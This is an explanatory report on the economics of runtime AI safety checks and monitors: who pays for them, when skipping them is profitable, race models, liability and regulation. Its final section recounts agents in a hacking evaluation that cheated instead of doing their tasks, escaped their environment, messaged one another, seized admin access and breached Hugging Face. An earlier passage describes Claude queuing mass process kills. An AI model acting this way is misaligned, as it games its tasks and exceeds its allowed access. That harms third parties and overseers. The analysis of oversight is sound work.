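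Many checks never appear as a separate cost. One developer's roughly 100 coding agents used $1.3 million of OpenAI tokens in 30 days, according to DEV Community. Among other tasks, the agents reviewed pull requests, scanned code for security problems, and wrote fixes, but the published total doesn't separate the checks from the other work.

### A safety check that changed payers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked users to approve most commands, which took their time and attention. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead and blocks dangerous ones. Users initially paid for that model's tokens. In August, Anthropic began paying for them on most subscription plans.

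According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the second model reviews most shell commands and network operations. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without a review, apart from some protected files. For each review, Claude Code sends the proposed action and part of the session's history to the second model, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

Suppose a coding task costs $5 and includes 40 commands that need review. If the reviewer reads 5,000 tokens and writes 20 for each command, the reviews cost about 61 cents at Sonnet 5's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, an overhead of 12%. The real figure could be much lower, since Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned only of a "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay.

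Even when the user paid for the checks, they probably cost less than asking a person to approve each command. Approving 40 commands at five seconds each takes more than three minutes, which costs over $5 at $100 an hour. People are also worse at catching dangerous commands. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is very large.

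Anthropic has good reasons to absorb the cost. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and charging for auto mode, which is safer, would give users another reason to skip them. Auto mode also lets the agent work longer without interruption. Among business customers, people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been heavier users anyway. Anthropic earns more when the agent does more work on accounts that pay by the token.

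It is less clear when the charge ended for Enterprise customers and those who pay by the token. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a developer's personal site, dates the change to a release on 19 September 2026, but Anthropic's documentation still listed the charge a few days later. By November, many sessions relied on a check made on Anthropic's servers, according to the company's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The charge has therefore probably ended for most customers, even if the documentation was updated late.

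### Flat subscriptions and charges per token

A subscriber pays the same fee however much they use the model, so each extra check comes out of the provider's margin. *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis for a subscriber who uses the full allowance. A check with 5% overhead would add $700 to that $14,000, more than three times the subscription fee. Most people use far less, but Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, expects always-on assistants to be costly for OpenAI. Monitoring an assistant that works all day also costs more than monitoring one that answers a few questions.

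A provider that bills by the token can pass the cost of a check on to the customer, and it makes a profit if it charges more for the check's tokens than they cost to compute. The customer then has a reason to save money by turning off an optional check or applying it to fewer requests.

A provider that charges flat fees can also recover the cost of a check without raising them. If it cuts everyone's weekly allowance by 5% to make room for the check, subscribers bear the cost because they pay the same fee for less use of the model.

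### Paying only for results

In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could pay this way for tasks such as handling support requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* adds that OpenAI hasn't announced the arrangement and that the prices and terms are unknown.

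Some customer support companies already charge by result. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolves and nothing for the others. Zendesk charges roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution. Salesforce instead launched its agent at $2 per conversation, resolved or not, and later offered to charge about 10 cents per action, which customers still pay when the action fails.

Outcome pricing gives the seller a financial reason to check its answers. Let P be the price of a completed job, c the cost of an attempt and q the chance that it succeeds. The seller's average profit per attempt is

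qP − c.

A check that costs k, including any corrections it leads to, and raises the success rate from q to q′ is profitable if

(q′ − q)P > k.

Suppose a support conversation has ten exchanges, and a judge model checks each for 0.6 cents, as in the worked example. The checks cost 6 cents per conversation. At Intercom's price, they pay for themselves if they raise the share of resolved conversations by more than about 6 percentage points. Ten checks by the cheap guard model cost 0.14 cents, so they would need to raise that share by only about 0.14 points. However, a guard model screens for forbidden content and wouldn't fix many wrong answers.

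Under token billing, the seller gets paid for failed attempts too, though better answers may still win it customers. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, a customer who retries until the job succeeds pays c/q on average. At a 50% success rate, each completed job therefore costs twice as much as a single attempt.

However, the seller bears only part of the cost of an error. If a support agent wrongly promises a $200 refund, the seller may lose its $0.99 fee while the deployer bears the $200, unless the contract or the law makes the seller liable. The seller also has no reason to look for errors that still count as successes, such as a wrong answer that a customer might accept and leave satisfied. Outcome pricing doesn't fund misuse monitoring either, because an agent that helps someone commit fraud has also completed the job.

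Deciding what counts as success can require another runtime check. Zendesk bills only for resolutions that a language model confirms within 72 hours of the conversation. The customer pays for an unsolved problem if the model wrongly confirms a resolution, and Zendesk loses the fee if the model wrongly rejects one. Zendesk therefore has a financial interest in the model being lenient, which is a reason for customers to audit a sample of the model's decisions.

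Most buyers don't yet prefer outcome pricing. The Next Web cites a survey by the research firm Futurum Group in which 43% preferred to pay by use and 27% by outcome. Outcomes are also harder to define for a long coding project than for a support request.

### Costs without an invoice

End users rarely see a charge for checking, but it can delay or interrupt their work. In Claude Code, each review adds a trip to the server before the command runs. At Gusto, which adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Claude usually finds another way to proceed, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which takes their attention.

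Users are also harmed by many of the errors that checks miss. In Anthropic's test, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In ordinary use, a command like that could delete the user's files or send their passwords to a stranger.

Some AI errors affect people who had no part in buying the system. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips during training. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Without it, colleagues unconnected to the session could have lost work.

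When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company suffered the damage. 数码风物志 also cites a report that OpenAI notified dozens of governments, universities and other institutions about its agents' activities. These organisations would have benefited from better monitoring, but they had no way to buy it from OpenAI beforehand. Customers who pay for checks pay nothing on these organisations' behalf.

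### Who bears the cost after prices adjust

The party billed for a check may not be the one that bears its cost. A deployer that pays AWS for filters can raise the price of its chatbot. A provider that includes a check for free can raise its token prices, or cut them more slowly than it otherwise would. Economists likewise distinguish between who sends a tax to the government and who bears its burden.

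In a competitive market, the share of a small added cost that buyers bear is approximately

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer when the price rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers reduce what they buy. If the supply elasticity is 4 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers pay 80% of the cost of a check. Their share is the same whether the seller includes that cost in its price or charges for it separately.

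Who pays therefore depends largely on whether competitors run the check too. If every provider has to run it, customers can't avoid the cost by switching, so providers will probably pass most of it on in prices. If only one provider runs it, raising its prices would send customers to its rivals. The formula doesn't strictly apply to a single company, but it shows the direction of the effect. If the demand elasticity were 16 instead of 1, buyers would pay only 20% of the cost and the provider would pay the rest.

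The cost of checking internal research, by contrast, doesn't rise with each sale. OpenAI can cover it without raising prices, but then has less money for training or for its shareholders. While the company is losing money, its shareholders pay for the checks. To become profitable, it will eventually need enough revenue to cover monitoring and its other costs, so a promise not to pass on the cost today doesn't determine who will pay in 2030.

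Any of this would be hard to see in actual prices. AWS cut the price of one filter by 85% in a single day, and a check that adds 1% to a provider's costs could easily go unnoticed among changes that large.

### Can a buyer tell whether a check ran?

A deployer can test whether a provider runs a check as promised if the check's results are visible. Suppose a provider promises that a judge model reads every reply and catches 80% of bad ones. The deployer could submit 100 requests known to produce bad replies and count how many the system blocks. If the judge were reading only half the traffic, the system would block about 40 instead of 80.

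Smaller reductions are harder to spot. In the earlier example, replacing a judge that reads everything with a cheap cascade lowered the detection rate from 80% to 72%. With 100 test cases, chance alone typically shifts the result by about four percentage points, so the deployer would need a few hundred cases to be confident of the difference. At about a cent per request, that would cost a few dollars. Finding test cases that resemble real attacks is harder, and the result may soon be out of date. AWS, for example, updates its filters automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them.

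Customers can't test whether a provider runs a check if they never see its result. A harmless request gets the same reply whether a monitor checks it and finds nothing or no monitor runs. A provider might also claim to generate five answers and return the most common one, but the customer sees only one answer either way. Customers of a closed model also can't run the provider's probes themselves, because they can't read the model's activations.

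A separate charge for a check is some evidence that it ran. When Claude Code's reviews counted towards token usage, a customer could in principle look for them in the bill. Now that Anthropic runs most of them on its own servers for free, customers have to rely more on what the software reports. Blocked actions still show that the reviewer is working, and if the server can't check an action, Claude Code in some configurations denies it or asks the user. Neither shows how thoroughly the reviewer examined the actions it allowed.

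Deployers can avoid relying on the provider by buying a check from someone else. AWS's filters also work with models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and they return a result for each text they check. But if the provider already runs a similar check, the deployer may pay for both. A deployer who can't tell whether the provider's check runs has little reason to pay extra for it, so a provider that does run it will find it harder to recover the cost.

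## When skipping a check is profitable

A company has a financial reason to run a check only if the check prevents company losses greater than the cost of running it. When errors mostly harm other people, the company can save money by skipping a check that would be well worth running for society as a whole.

### The rule for running a check

Suppose that a share e of a deployer's requests produce an error, and each error that reaches a user costs the deployer L. Without a check, errors cost it eL per request on average. With a check that has a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f, it pays a price c on every request, r to repair each error caught and a for each false alarm. The average cost per request is then

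c + e(1 − d)L + edr + (1 − e)fa.

This is less than eL, so that the check pays for itself, if

e · d · (L − r) > c + (1 − e) · f · a.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a check costs $0.005, a little less than the judge model in the worked example. 2% of answers contain an error, and the check catches 70% of those errors but also flags 3% of good answers. Each caught error costs $0.02 to repair, and each false flag also costs $0.02. An error costs the deployer $0.20, perhaps in refunds and lost customers, but costs society $5, including the harm to everyone else.

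| Per million requests | Deployer ($0.20 per error) | Society ($5 per error) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided on 14,000 errors | $2,800 | $70,000 |
| Repairs | −$280 | −$280 |
| Price of the check | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| 29,400 false alarms | −$588 | −$588 |
| Net gain from checking | −$3,068 | $64,132 |

The deployer gains $3,068 by skipping the check, while other people lose $67,200. Each error costs them $4.80, which economists call an externality because it falls on outsiders. The deployer would run the check if each error cost it more than about 42 cents, or 8% of the loss to society.

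That threshold rises as models improve. If only 0.5% of answers were wrong, the check would cost as much as before but catch a quarter as many errors, and the threshold would be $1.62. Society would still gain from the check. The threshold also depends on how false alarms are handled. An automatic second attempt might cost two cents. If a person instead spent five minutes on each false alarm at $20 an hour, each would cost $1.67, the threshold would be $3.88, and most of society's gain would disappear.

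A deployer can also check only its riskiest traffic. If it can identify a tenth of requests that contain half the errors, checking those earns it $706 for every million requests it receives. Checking the rest would lose it $3,774, although society would gain almost $30,000. A profit-seeking deployer may therefore run a check but apply it to far too little traffic.

### Races for a prize

When companies are racing to build better models, a check can cost a company more than the market price of the compute it uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If chips are scarce, the cost of a check is whatever the company would have gained by using those chips for research or customers.

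Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out an early model of such a race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system avoids disaster. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner chooses

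safety = lead in capability / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. To win, the runner-up has to choose a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.5, the runner-up can win with a safety level of 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it. Losing is worth the same, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would prefer to cut corners and win. If enmity were 0.8, the runner-up would prefer this whenever the leader's safety level was above 0.25.

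More competitors make the race more dangerous because the leader's average lead shrinks. With enmity at 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average risk of disaster is 75% with two developers and 87.5% with five.

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster imposes a cost on every developer. Performance p and the odds s of avoiding a disaster are

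p = B · Xₚ^β and s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ),

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for each, A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

If identical developers double both uses of compute, they multiply the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the odds fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute reduces safety exactly when θ exceeds α/β. They could not solve the model algebraically, so they tested this result numerically for many parameter values. For runtime checks, θ might be high if more capable agents leave longer records that are harder to judge.

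A developer in these races has two reasons to neglect safety: it wants to win, and it bears only part of the harm it risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two in a model of three labs. In the baseline scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project rather than an estimate.

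In this model, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. These figures imply that making each lab bear all the risk it adds would close roughly 60% to 70% of the difference, even if the labs kept racing. The shares closed by removing each force first add up to more than 100% because each force strengthens the other.

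### Markets that reward safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful result about ordinary commercial errors. Tsoy models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Only the firms bear the cost of such accidents. The provider first invests in safety training, then negotiates fees with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

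A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / N^β,

where N is the amount of useful safety-training data behind its model, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents without additional training, and β determines how quickly data reduces it. If the firms do the extra training themselves, each chooses

N = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the price of data and A is how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises.

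A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms selling moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5) and β = 1, the formulas give 53% more safety data than the industry's optimum.

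Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces the data each firm wants by 17%, because each has less output to spread the cost over. With enough firms, the total can rise again, since the provider's training benefits all of them and becomes more valuable as their number grows.

The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about what safety does for a competitor:

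| | Jensen and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | One prize for the winner | Sales divided among firms |
| Who bears a failure | Every developer | The firm whose product failed |
| Effect of safety spending on competitiveness | Uses compute that could improve performance | Lowers the firm's own costs |
| Kind of harm | Disaster | Ordinary errors, not catastrophes |

Jensen and colleagues allow for a case closer to Tsoy's. They suggest that θ may be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy an unsafe one.

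The rule for a single check shows when Tsoy's result should carry over to runtime checks. If a check saves the deployer more than it costs, it lowers the deployer's unit cost, and competition gives the deployer a further reason to run it. If it costs more than it saves, as in the example with a 20-cent loss, a deployer that runs it also loses business to rivals that skip it.

The provider's incentives are weaker in Tsoy's model. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $60 and save its customers $100, and negotiation gives the provider half of those savings. It would receive $50, so it wouldn't make the improvement, even though the savings would exceed the cost by $40. The customers would be willing to pay more collectively, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when it charges for subscriptions than when it charges by the token. Underinvestment matters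 for runtime checks because only the company running a closed model can use probes, the cheapest kind of check, on it.

### When people have to do the checking

The models so far treat safety as something a company can buy with compute or data. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce input is human verification. As computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, it becomes cheaper to automate a task. The cost of verifying the result is

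wage × time until an error shows / experience.

A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment was bad. People with more experience can judge an outcome sooner, but they also earn higher wages. If expertise doubles and the wage more than doubles, verification becomes more expensive.

A company can afford to verify a task if verification costs less than the most it would pay for safety on that task. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Deploying an unverified system for these tasks is in the company's own interest, because it keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect the zone to grow as automation gets cheaper faster than verification does.

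They also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. Evidence that AI judges repeat each other's mistakes supports this, but human verification isn't always better. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The argument is more convincing for the last stage of a cascade, where people resolve the cases that machines can't, and for work whose errors take years to appear.

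### The case that there is no tax

If a check makes a product more reliable, customers may pay extra for it. A company that sells unreliable answers may also lose its reputation or have to compensate customers under its contracts. Catalini and colleagues themselves argue that verification is becoming a company's most defensible advantage, because rivals can easily copy cheap output but not a record of trusted results. On this view, checking is an ordinary part of making a good product, and the tax is zero or negative.

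The example suggests that this is often true for errors that customers notice. If a customer is worth $50 in future profit, an error with a 0.84% chance of driving that customer away costs the deployer 42 cents on average, which is enough to justify the check. Many businesses would face a higher chance than that, so the check would be justified even without a contractual penalty.

Reputation is a weaker deterrent if buyers rarely find out who cut corners. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team that is exposed earns nothing. Suppose an unsafe team is twice as fast as its safe rival, so it takes two thirds of the market if it isn't exposed. If it were safe, it would get half the market and pay 5% of the market's value for safety. Cutting corners is therefore more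 profitable unless the chance of exposure is above about a third. This counts only market revenue, and a prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

When harms are rare, a buyer can learn little from a company's clean record about whether it checks its outputs. If one request in ten million causes $1 million of damage, the same check would cost about $5,600 per million requests and save society about $70,000. But among deployers handling a million requests a year, 61% of those without the check would have had no incident after five years, compared with 86% of those with it.

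Delay also weakens the incentive to check. If a company discounts future losses by 20% a year, a $1 loss that arrives in five years counts as 40 cents today, just below the threshold for running the check. The manager who saved money by skipping the check may also have left by then.

Harm to third parties is the hardest case because they have no contract with the company and no purchases to withdraw. A customer who uses a model to commit fraud may be satisfied with it, so the private loss L from such an "error" could be zero in the rule. Even a free check would then cost the company money through repairs and false alarms. Bad publicity or the threat of new laws may still give a large provider a reason to act, but a small deployer may expect neither.

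### Liability

Liability raises L by making the deployer pay for harm to others. In the main example, outsiders bear $4.80 of the loss from each error. If the deployer expected to pay for that harm in just 5% of cases, its private loss would rise to 44 cents per error, and it would run the check.

The deployer must expect to pay for a much larger share of the harm before it will run a better check. Suppose an alternative costs $0.02 and catches 95% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate. It is worth the extra 1.5 cents to society, but the deployer will choose it only if it expects to pay more than $3.02 per error, or about 59% of the harm. Weak liability can therefore be enough to make a company run some check without being enough to make it run a better one.

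Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, gives two reasons why liability is often weak: victims may not sue, and the company may be unable to pay. A deployer with assets of $50,000 can lose at most $50,000 in the rare $1 million accident, so the check saves it at most $3,500 per million requests and costs $5,600. The check would be unprofitable even if the deployer were certain to be held liable. Regulation is also imperfect, because regulators don't know every company's risks. Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

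The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for their financial losses. It cites JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its agent with the customer. So the directive raises L for an agent that injures someone, but not for one that makes a bad payment.

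Courts can also shift losses. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That reasoning makes it harder for a company to leave the checking to its customers.

Broader liability rules remain uncertain. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right considers the EU's existing AI Act sufficient. In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators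 wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

Whether the law holds the provider or the deployer liable may matter less than expected. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from deployers to the provider changes the fees but not safety investment or profits, because the provider passes the cost back to the deployers. This result requires the two sides to bargain over the deployers' safety measures. If a deployer can't see whether the provider ran its probes, it can't make the contract depend on them, and making the provider liable could then change what the provider does.

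In Tsoy's model, new liability makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the product less profitable, so firms sell less and have less reason to invest in safety. Safety investment rises if firms can prevent most of the added losses and may fall if they can't.

### Audits, fines and shared standards

A fine can make skipping the check unprofitable. In the main example, skipping saves the deployer $3,068 per million requests, so if inspectors had a 1% chance of discovering it, the fine would have to exceed about $307,000 per million requests. More frequent audits allow smaller fines, which matters for companies that couldn't pay large ones.

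A rule aimed at the wrong company can reduce safety, according to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a provider builds a general model and a deployer improves it for a particular use. Suppose each receives $1 per unit of safety in the final product, and adding x units costs x²/2 dollars. Each maximizes its profit by adding one unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and the provider makes a profit of $1.50.

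Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6. If the provider adds nothing, the deployer still has to reach 1.6 to stay in business. The provider can therefore earn $1.60 without spending anything, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Also requiring the provider to add at least one unit brings safety back to 2.

Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for either the provider or the firms never reduce safety investment, though very strict ones can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using its AI model. This result also assumes perfect enforcement. Regulating both the provider and the firms seems safer, since it works in either model.

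If every company must meet the same standard, none can win customers by skipping an unprofitable check. The standard should specify a detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, because companies told only to "run a check" have a reason to buy the cheapest one.

Safety standards may not be enough when labs are racing for a prize. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's race model, the accord doesn't slow the labs because each still gains as much from going faster. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would lower the model's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

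Bova and colleagues propose changing the prize instead. Under a "windfall clause", developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, so losing the race matters less. If all of them pledge half, and consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 37.5%. In the earlier race example, this would raise the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.8. It would be difficult to ensure that a company powerful enough to win such a prize kept its promise.

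### Cheaper checks and subsidised compute

Reducing the price of a check can make it profitable without any new law. In the main example, the check costs $0.005, and the deployer would run it if it cost less than about $0.0019. The cascade described earlier, which combines a probe, a judge and a random sample, cost about a fourteenth as much as using the judge on everything and kept 90% of the judge's detections. With those proportions and the same number of false alarms, the deployer would gain about $1,300 per million requests by checking. Society would gain $61,800, nearly as much as from the full check.

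Cheaper checks help most when the company already bears some of the loss. If it bears none of the loss, as with some kinds of misuse, even a cheaper check is unprofitable.

A subsidy affects the deployer the same way a lower price does. Paying the deployer slightly more than $3,068 per million requests to run the original check would prevent $67,200 of harm to others. But the government would have to verify that the check ran, or deployers could take the money and skip it.

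A discount on all compute is riskier because a company can use it to improve performance instead. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, this discount reduces safety whenever θ exceeds α/β. A modest subsidy to just one developer may also intensify the race, while a very large one puts its recipient so far ahead that it can be safe without losing its lead. If safety is much harder to achieve at high performance, subsidising the more productive developer is generally better than helping its rival catch up, though no subsidy may be better still.

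Money also doesn't immediately create more chips, so extra safety work has to take them from customers or from research. Gan's study of compute allocation compares these two sources for safety research. Taking compute from customers doesn't change the pace of progress, while taking it from capability research delays better models and the extra computing power customers could get once that research is finished. In the study's baseline, customers lose less when the compute comes from research if finishing that research would increase customer services by less than 34%. The same is true if research uses more than about 64% of compute. According to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that customers would lose less if the lab got compute for more safety work by slowing its research rather than by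 cutting their service.

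## What companies have done under cost and competitive pressure

Showing that commercial pressure made a company skip a check requires evidence that a worthwhile check was missing and that cost or competition was the reason. The public record often contains evidence of only one of these. In the best-documented case, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a check was clearly missing, but the reason is much less clear.

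### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well agents could exploit software flaws, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Some agents looked for the answers instead of doing the tasks. They broke out of their isolated environment and guessed that the solutions might be stored on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

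OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block hacking, because blocking would have hidden what the models could do. That decision was unrelated to cost. A monitor that only raises an alarm would have interfered much less with the measurement. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, but it wasn't running them on this evaluation. In the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

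The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came on 19 July. A page by 10 July would have come about nine days sooner. OpenAI estimated the 10 July date after studying the attack in detail, so the monitor it had in July might have done worse. However, OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a check it recommends to users of its coding agent, on records of the attack. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI was offering customers a check that could probably have caught the attack, but didn't use it on its own evaluation.

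An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI had several warnings that agents were misusing Artifactory, a service that gave the agents access to software packages.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board |
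| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the scan to the evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day |

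Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. Wider monitoring might have revealed more about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew enough on 5 July to shut down a compromised service. OpenAI doesn't explain why it resumed the evaluations when it did, so the decision isn't evidence of a cost motive. A longer pause would have delayed results, which matters to a company competing with rivals, but staff may also have underestimated the danger.

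### Why OpenAI monitored only some of its work

In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use of its most advanced models and their training by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The incident report describes a narrower focus, mainly on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. If the report is right, many training runs also went unmonitored. That would fit with OpenAI's finding, from a review of old records after the breach, that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the incident.

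Both accounts attribute the gap to OpenAI's judgement of the risks, and neither mentions cost. But a company with unlimited chips and staff wouldn't have to choose which work to monitor, so some limit on computing power, engineers' time or people to respond to alerts must have made OpenAI choose. A deployer that checks only its riskiest requests makes the same kind of choice, which works only if it ranks the risks correctly. OpenAI's monitoring left out an evaluation that prompted its models to hack.

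Monitoring that evaluation would have cost OpenAI less than its later search for other unintended activity in its records, which cost more than $500,000 a day. A month at that rate would cost $15 million, enough to monitor $75 million of inference at a 20% overhead.

Before a breach, a company has to weigh the potential loss by its probability. If OpenAI had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay that $15 million, the expected loss would have been $15,000, enough to justify monitoring only $75,000 of inference. A company that underestimates a risk can make the same decision as one that is reluctant to pay, so we can't infer the motive from the gap in coverage.

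State officials have made more serious accusations. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states promised to protect citizens from "those who prioritize profits over Americans and their safety". They cited press reports that investigators of earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems, and that OpenAI ran so many evaluations at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

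The quoted report says only that the tests "yielded cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected", without identifying who disconnected them or why. Competition could explain the pace of testing, but the fact that staff were overstretched doesn't prove that anyone refused to pay for a check.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. If true, these allegations would show that checks were missing and that OpenAI knew the danger, but not that it neglected the danger because of money.

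Internal documents could show whether commercial pressure or misjudgement kept OpenAI from monitoring more widely. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards, including more human monitoring. A record of managers rejecting such a recommendation because of the cost or delay would be direct evidence of a commercial motive. If nobody recommended wider monitoring, misjudgement would be the more likely explanation.

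### Pauses and wider monitoring

OpenAI's actions after the breach fit less well with the idea that it skips checks to save money. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI says securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays". It also accepted the monitors' 20% overhead, so about a sixth of the compute used on monitored work goes to the monitors.

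According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then began a second pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In June, by contrast, on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after a warning. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, one of several models it has held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

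By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses involving tools. It had also built Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. OpenAI's most advanced research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. The safeguard is therefore harder to neglect, because an outage interrupts research.

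OpenAI did not skip a check in any of these decisions, and each one took time or compute. However, the decisions followed a public breach and threats of legal action, which made another failure much more expensive. They show that OpenAI will spend time or compute on checks under those conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do under other conditions, or of what a rival that had no such breach would do.

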